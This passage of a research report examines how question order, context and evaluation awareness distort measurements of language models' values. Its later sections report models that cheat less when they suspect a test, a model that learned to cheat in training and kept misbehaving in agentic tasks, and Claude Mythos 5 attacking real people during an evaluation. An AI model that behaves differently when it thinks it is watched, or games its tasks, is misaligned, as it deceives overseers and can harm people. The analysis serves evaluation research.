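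The strict test avoids this problem because it requires all three probabilities to be between about 0.42 and 0.58. The pass rate was higher when the two nouns had similar meanings, and was 0.50% for the most similar pairs. BERT gives similar nouns more nearly equal probabilities, so we would expect this pattern whether or not its workings have anything in common with quantum theory.

### GPT-5's fallacies

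Imannezhad and colleagues base their quantum interpretation on different evidence. GPT-5 committed almost no double fallacies, its totals were nearly perfect, and personas that scored higher for conjunction fallacies also scored higher for disjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.97). They say this pattern matches early quantum models without noise.

The totals don't help us choose between the theories, because classical probability also requires them to be correct. Small mismatches between estimates would also produce single fallacies and hardly any double ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on the correlation.

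It is simple arithmetic, not a published finding, that a correlation this high needs no quantum model. The researchers score each pair of events by how far the estimates break each rule:

$$C=\max\{0,P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A)\}+\max\{0,P(A\text{ and }B)-P(B)\}$$

$$D=\max\{0,P(A)-P(A\text{ or }B)\}+\max\{0,P(B)-P(A\text{ or }B)\}$$

If a judge's estimates obey the ordinary addition rule, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), then, as shown earlier, "A or B" falls below one event by exactly as much as "A and B" exceeds the other. Each term in D therefore matches a term in C, so the two scores are equal for every pair of events, however bad the estimate of "A and B" is. Each judge's average scores are then equal too, and if these averages vary between judges, the correlation is exactly 1. Small departures from the rule would lower it slightly, perhaps to 0.97.

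With the angles used earlier for Linda, the early quantum model instead predicts that the two fallacies occur together but differ in size. It puts "feminist and bank teller" 28 points above "bank teller". It calculates the probability of "feminist or bank teller" as one minus the probability of denying both, starting with the likelier denial. That gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.41 = 0.60, which is 15 points below the 75% for "feminist".

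Imannezhad and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5 obeyed the addition rule. Its accurate totals make this plausible but don't guarantee it, because the rule concerns different sums. The researchers could find out by comparing C and D for each pair of states, using data they already have.

The correlation might also come from the choice of states. Each persona judged one of two sets of three states, and the set strongly affected both fallacies. If one set produced more of both, pooling the personas would create a high correlation even if the two fallacies were unrelated within each set. Calculating the correlation separately for each set would check this.

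### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Another test of the QQ equality alone wouldn't decide between projection and repetition, because both predict it. They differ in how often the second answer contradicts the first. Under repetition with rate r, the chance of a contradiction depends on how popular each answer to B is in first place:

$$\text{after yes to }A:\ (1-r)\,p(B_n)\qquad\text{after no to }A:\ (1-r)\,p(B_y)$$

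In the two-dimensional projective model, the two chances are equal and depend only on the angle between the questions. Kang proves this difference but couldn't test it because his data were saturated.

A researcher could use it by asking the same two questions under many personas that change the first-place rates. The table shows the predicted chance of a contradiction if r is 0.5 and the angle is 30°.

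| Yes to B in first place | Repetition, after yes to A | Repetition, after no to A | Two-dimensional projection, after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Changing the persona affects the repetition figures but not the projective ones, provided the persona changes the state and not the angle. Supporters of the quantum account would need to accept that condition before seeing the data.

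Projective models with more dimensions don't have to keep the two chances equal, but they can't allow too little disagreement. Because the overlap s is never larger than $\sqrt{p(A_y)\,p(B_y)}$,

$$\text{disagreement}\;\ge\;\left(\sqrt{p(A_y)}-\sqrt{p(B_y)}\right)^2$$

In a projective model, if A gets a yes 80% of the time when asked first and B gets one 20% of the time, the two answers must disagree at least 20% of the time. A respondent who repeats the first answer with probability 0.8 would disagree only 13.6% of the time. Pair s1-07 also violated this bound, but it was saturated and its labels were unstable.

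Asking a language model A, then B, then A again would also test every projective model. If the language model always repeats its first answer to A, and A and B also show an order effect, then no projective model can explain the results, whatever its number of dimensions. This outcome seems likely, because Gemma never changed an answer it could see unless it received advice in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. The test would also need control runs with an unrelated question in place of B, to show how often the language model changes its answer for other reasons.

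The main practical requirement is to use questions on which the model is undecided. Every reading, including those taken after an unlikely first answer, should fall between, say, 10% and 90% under both labellings. If the model almost always gives the same answer, sampling it more often wouldn't help. The researcher should also analyse each persona separately because, as Kang warns, imbalances in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

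The answer letters should sometimes change meaning between the two questions, so that "yes" is A for one and B for the other. If the model then repeats the letter and reverses its answer, it is copying text. If it changes the letter and keeps the answer, the earlier answer has influenced its judgement of the second question, and it is then worth asking which theory describes that influence.

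## What do the effects mean for value elicitation and behavioural evaluations?

A researcher who only wants to know what a model values has to decide how far to trust a score that might have been different if the questions had come in another order. They don't have to choose between projection and repetition.

### Random variation and systematic shifts

Suppose two models differ by 5 points on a 100-point honesty scale, and each model's score varies with a standard deviation of 8 points from one random question order to another. With n independent orders per model, the standard error of the difference is

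$$\text{SE}=8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Twice the standard error equals 5 points when n is 20.5, so the researcher needs a minimum of about 21 orders per model for a 5-point difference to reach that threshold. If the true difference is 5 points, a study with 21 orders will find a difference above the threshold only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 40 orders.

Now suppose the researcher asked only bare questions, but people mostly use the models to write articles and posts. The two models score the same in those tasks, but the bare question raises one model's score by 3 points and lowers the other's by 2. The study will find a 5-point difference that does not exist in ordinary use. With 210 orders per model, that difference will be more than six times its standard error.

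Testing more contexts does help. If a model's score shifts between contexts with standard deviation τ and between orders with standard deviation σ, then testing k contexts with m orders in each gives an average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{km}}$$

With τ = 4 and σ = 8, testing 21 orders in one context gives a standard error of 4.4 points, and adding more orders cannot bring it below 4. Testing three orders in each of seven contexts takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The formula assumes that the seven contexts are a fair sample of how people use the model, which the researcher has to establish separately.

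Researchers also overstate their precision when they count related answers as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the unit of analysis, because a model's answers to paraphrases tend to agree. Thirty questions produce 180 answers, but if answers to the same question correlate at 0.5, these are equivalent to only about 51 independent answers. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A difference reported as two standard errors would then be only 0.8 to 1.2 standard errors.

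### Which claims are most exposed?

Exact exchange rates are the most fragile, since the ratio between two utilities typically varied 2.47-fold across five contexts in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. Rankings within a single domain are the next most fragile. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96 for the whole list but 0.88 among outcomes about human life. Between Qwen's two most different contexts, the correlation among those outcomes was only 0.42.

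Both kinds of error can distort small differences between models. The safest claims are about broad orderings, such as a model ranking nuclear war as worse than a housing crash, and about large differences that persist across formats.

A result that passes one robustness check may still fail another. In the earlier audit that found ChatGPT favouring the Global North, Kerche and colleagues got the same choice in 97% of cases when they swapped the options. Trhlik and colleagues then found that, in other models, the lean towards the North changed with the writing task.

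An overall score can also hide changes in specific behaviours. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of misbehaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them after harmful training, but the total didn't change.

### Do stated values predict behaviour?

A score can be stable and still be a poor predictor of what a model will do. *Alignment Revisited* borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences (the principles a model endorses when asked in general terms) and revealed preferences (the pattern in its choices in concrete cases).

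Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in related tasks. The models first answered standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, one item at a time. For the sexism task, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that carry gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, the models advised people facing everyday dilemmas.

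Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did. Reversing the answer scale was much more disruptive. One small Qwen model gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

The questionnaires related to one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism. The correlation was 0.47, which is suggestive at best, because with 17 models it would have to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual test. But the scores did not predict behaviour on the tasks. Correlations between the two were weak or negative, and for racism and sexism the models that behaved worst tended to have the best scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity.

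Could this just be noise in the scores? In classical test theory, the observed correlation between two measures is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{test}}\,R_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

where each R is the measure's reliability, the share of its variation between models that isn't random error. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. Random error therefore pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it, except by chance in a small sample. Sixteen models is a small sample, and several come from the same families. Still, the negative correlations suggest a systematic cause. Jung and colleagues propose that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

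Jung and colleagues used only one task per trait, and another task might have matched the questionnaire better. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) is more favourable about older GPT and Llama models, reporting that most of its validity tests succeeded and that newer versions did better. However, many of its statistics measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another. Jung and colleagues also found sensible relations between questionnaires, but those did not carry over to behaviour.

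By the same formula, an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything, so stability matters for prediction. But even a reliable score may measure the wrong thing. It would be useful to know whether the models with the steadiest questionnaire answers also behave most consistently with those answers. Jung and colleagues did not report that comparison, though their data would allow a rough version of it.

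Mahajan and colleagues' results with neutral replies provide some indirect evidence that strong stated preferences carry over to concrete choices better than weak ones. After they dropped the neutral replies, stated preferences also matched choices better in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). They found no sign of this relation when models were forced to choose at both stages.

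Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the models' choices match their stated values better, and Claude models' choices matched less well than before. If the models were merely failing to recall their stated values, the reminder should have helped.

### Behavioural evaluations

Behavioural evaluations avoid some of the problems of asking a model about its values by putting it in a scenario, such as an office task with a chance to cheat, and recording what it does. But its actions may also depend on context, including earlier turns, the wording of the scenario and the model's settings.

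Kaplan's experiment shows how much turning reasoning on or off can change the results of a behavioural evaluation. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on medical advice that ranged from entirely correct to entirely harmful, then tested it for self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share rose. An evaluation run only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have missed most of the change.

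The type of task can matter just as much. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat evaluations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

### How well models recognize tests

A model may also recognize that it is in an evaluation rather than in ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest models and 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

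These figures also depend on context. Changing the questions altered them by up to 8 points. They also varied with the source of the transcripts, and every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues prompted the models to think about testing, so the figures don't measure how often models do so unprompted.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how cues about preferences affect models' reasoning, 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested less than 5% of the time in every condition. Short preference questions may arouse less suspicion than elaborate safety scenarios. But if a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in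 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

Developers report the problem in their own system cards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

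### Does recognizing a test change behaviour?

Awareness distorts a result only if the model behaves differently because of it. Let t be the probability that a model thinks it is in a test during an evaluation, and u the probability that it thinks so in ordinary use. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

$$\text{rate in use}-\text{rate in test}=(t-u)\,(r_{\text{unaware}}-r_{\text{aware}})$$

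where each r is the rate of misbehaviour given what the model believes. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 34% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluations and 10% of ordinary tasks, the evaluation will show 12% cheating when the rate in use is 31%. If the two cheating rates were equal, the evaluation would be accurate however suspicious the model was.

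I have no need to invent the 7% and 34%.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

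A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), points the other way. It compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. The evaluations involved long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, so the evaluations understated their safety.

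Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For instance, an agent that believes it is being tested on persistence might ignore a warning that the evaluators wanted it to heed. The effect of stating a purpose could partly reconcile the two studies, because the line that affected Fable 5.2 also included a description of what the benchmark measured.

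System cards usually report more about how often models recognize tests than about how that affects their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its audits and found awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so the second bracket in the formula remains unknown.

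Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even when the model thinks the situation is artificial. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a questionnaire about harming others would not have revealed this behaviour.

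### Context that ought to matter

A good adviser changes their advice with the circumstances, so a model's change of answer need not count against a measurement, although this report has treated it that way so far. Mahajan and colleagues accept "depends" as a valid reply to a complex moral question. Won and colleagues treat a result as invalid as a measure of values when the model shows position lock. But when a model's choices follow the content and differ between two conditions, they hold that both results can be valid, each for its own condition.

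It is hard to tell whether added text gives a model a reason to change its answer or only distracts it. When a question has a right answer, added text is irrelevant if it doesn't change how likely each answer is to be right. The random letter strings that Zhang and colleagues used meet that definition. Value questions have no answer key, so researchers have to decide before the test which facts count as reasons, perhaps by asking a panel of people who haven't seen the model's answers.

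Evaluators can then add one fact at a time while keeping the task the same. For example, when the model is drafting a press release about a data leak, one version adds that the police have asked the company to say nothing for a week, which is a reason to wait before telling customers. Another version adds that the release must fit on one page, which is not a reason to wait. The table shows how often three invented models would tell the customers immediately.

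| Model | No added fact | Police request | One-page limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to reasons | 90% | 30% | 89% |
| Never changes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Changes with any added text | 90% | 40% | 45% |

The second model would get a perfect score on a test that used only irrelevant facts, and the third would look sensible on a test that used only the police request, so a test needs both kinds of fact. The researcher should also repeat the unaltered prompt to see how much the answers vary by chance, and should measure shifts for each question as well as on average.

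Asking the model to justify its change of answer is a poor substitute, given the invalid justifications that Mythos 5 produced.

Anthropic's published principles for Claude treat being tested as irrelevant to how it should behave. The passage that cheema quotes includes "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The July incident is a strong reply to the objection that a model has less reason for restraint when it knows it is in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. The model could be wrong about being in a simulation, and the people it targeted in July were real.

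### A procedure for eliciting values

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Jung et al., 2025) applies three of psychologists' existing measurement standards to models: repeating a test should give the same result, equivalent wordings should give consistent results, and items meant to measure the same thing should agree. The third is the hardest to apply to models. Jung and colleagues left out the statistics normally used for it because they require a sample of different individuals, and it is unclear what such a sample of models would be.

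The following procedure combines the first two standards with checks for the effects described in earlier sections.

1. Write down the claim and the uses it is supposed to cover. A claim about answers to chat questions needs fewer contexts than a claim about what a model values in general.
2. Ask each question in a fresh session, which prevents carry-over. Where questions must share a session, draw a new random order each time, so that order effects become noise that averaging can reduce. If people will use the model in long conversations, test those separately, because carry-over is then part of the behaviour of interest.
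3. Put every option in every position and swap the labels independently. Report how often the choice followed the letter or the position, since the average alone can make position lock look like neutrality.
4. Reword each question in several ways, including one that swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". Count the questions, not the rewordings, when calculating the standard error.
5. Let the model decline or say that it has no preference in one run, and force a choice in another. The first shows how many of the forced choices reflect a clear preference. Report the share of neutral replies, because some small Mistral models gave them in nearly every dilemma.
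6. Check for saturation before treating next-token probabilities as a distribution, as Kang recommends. A saturated answer that survives the two previous kinds of change, to labels and to wording, still shows which option the model favours. It doesn't show how strongly.
7. Repeat the test in several deployment contexts, with reasoning on and off, and through the same product or interface that users will have. Include some contexts that give the model a reason to change its answer and some that don't.
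8. Run the whole test twice on the same model. Any difference between the runs is noise, and a difference between two models has to be clearly larger to mean anything. Kaplan calls this a null test, and also recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed.
9. Report the result for each condition as well as the average, so that readers can look up the one closest to their own use.

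Instructions to be careful or impartial aren't on the list, because they did not reliably remove order effects in the experiments on criminal cases.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of prompts. Two option orders, two labellings, three wordings, four contexts and two reasoning settings make 96 versions of each question, or 4,800 prompts for a set of 50 questions, before any repeats. A smaller design draws the order, labels and wording at random for each prompt and tests only the contexts and reasoning settings separately. If that still requires too many prompts, it is usually better to cut repeats within a context than to cut contexts, because repeats don't reduce the error from testing in the wrong contexts.
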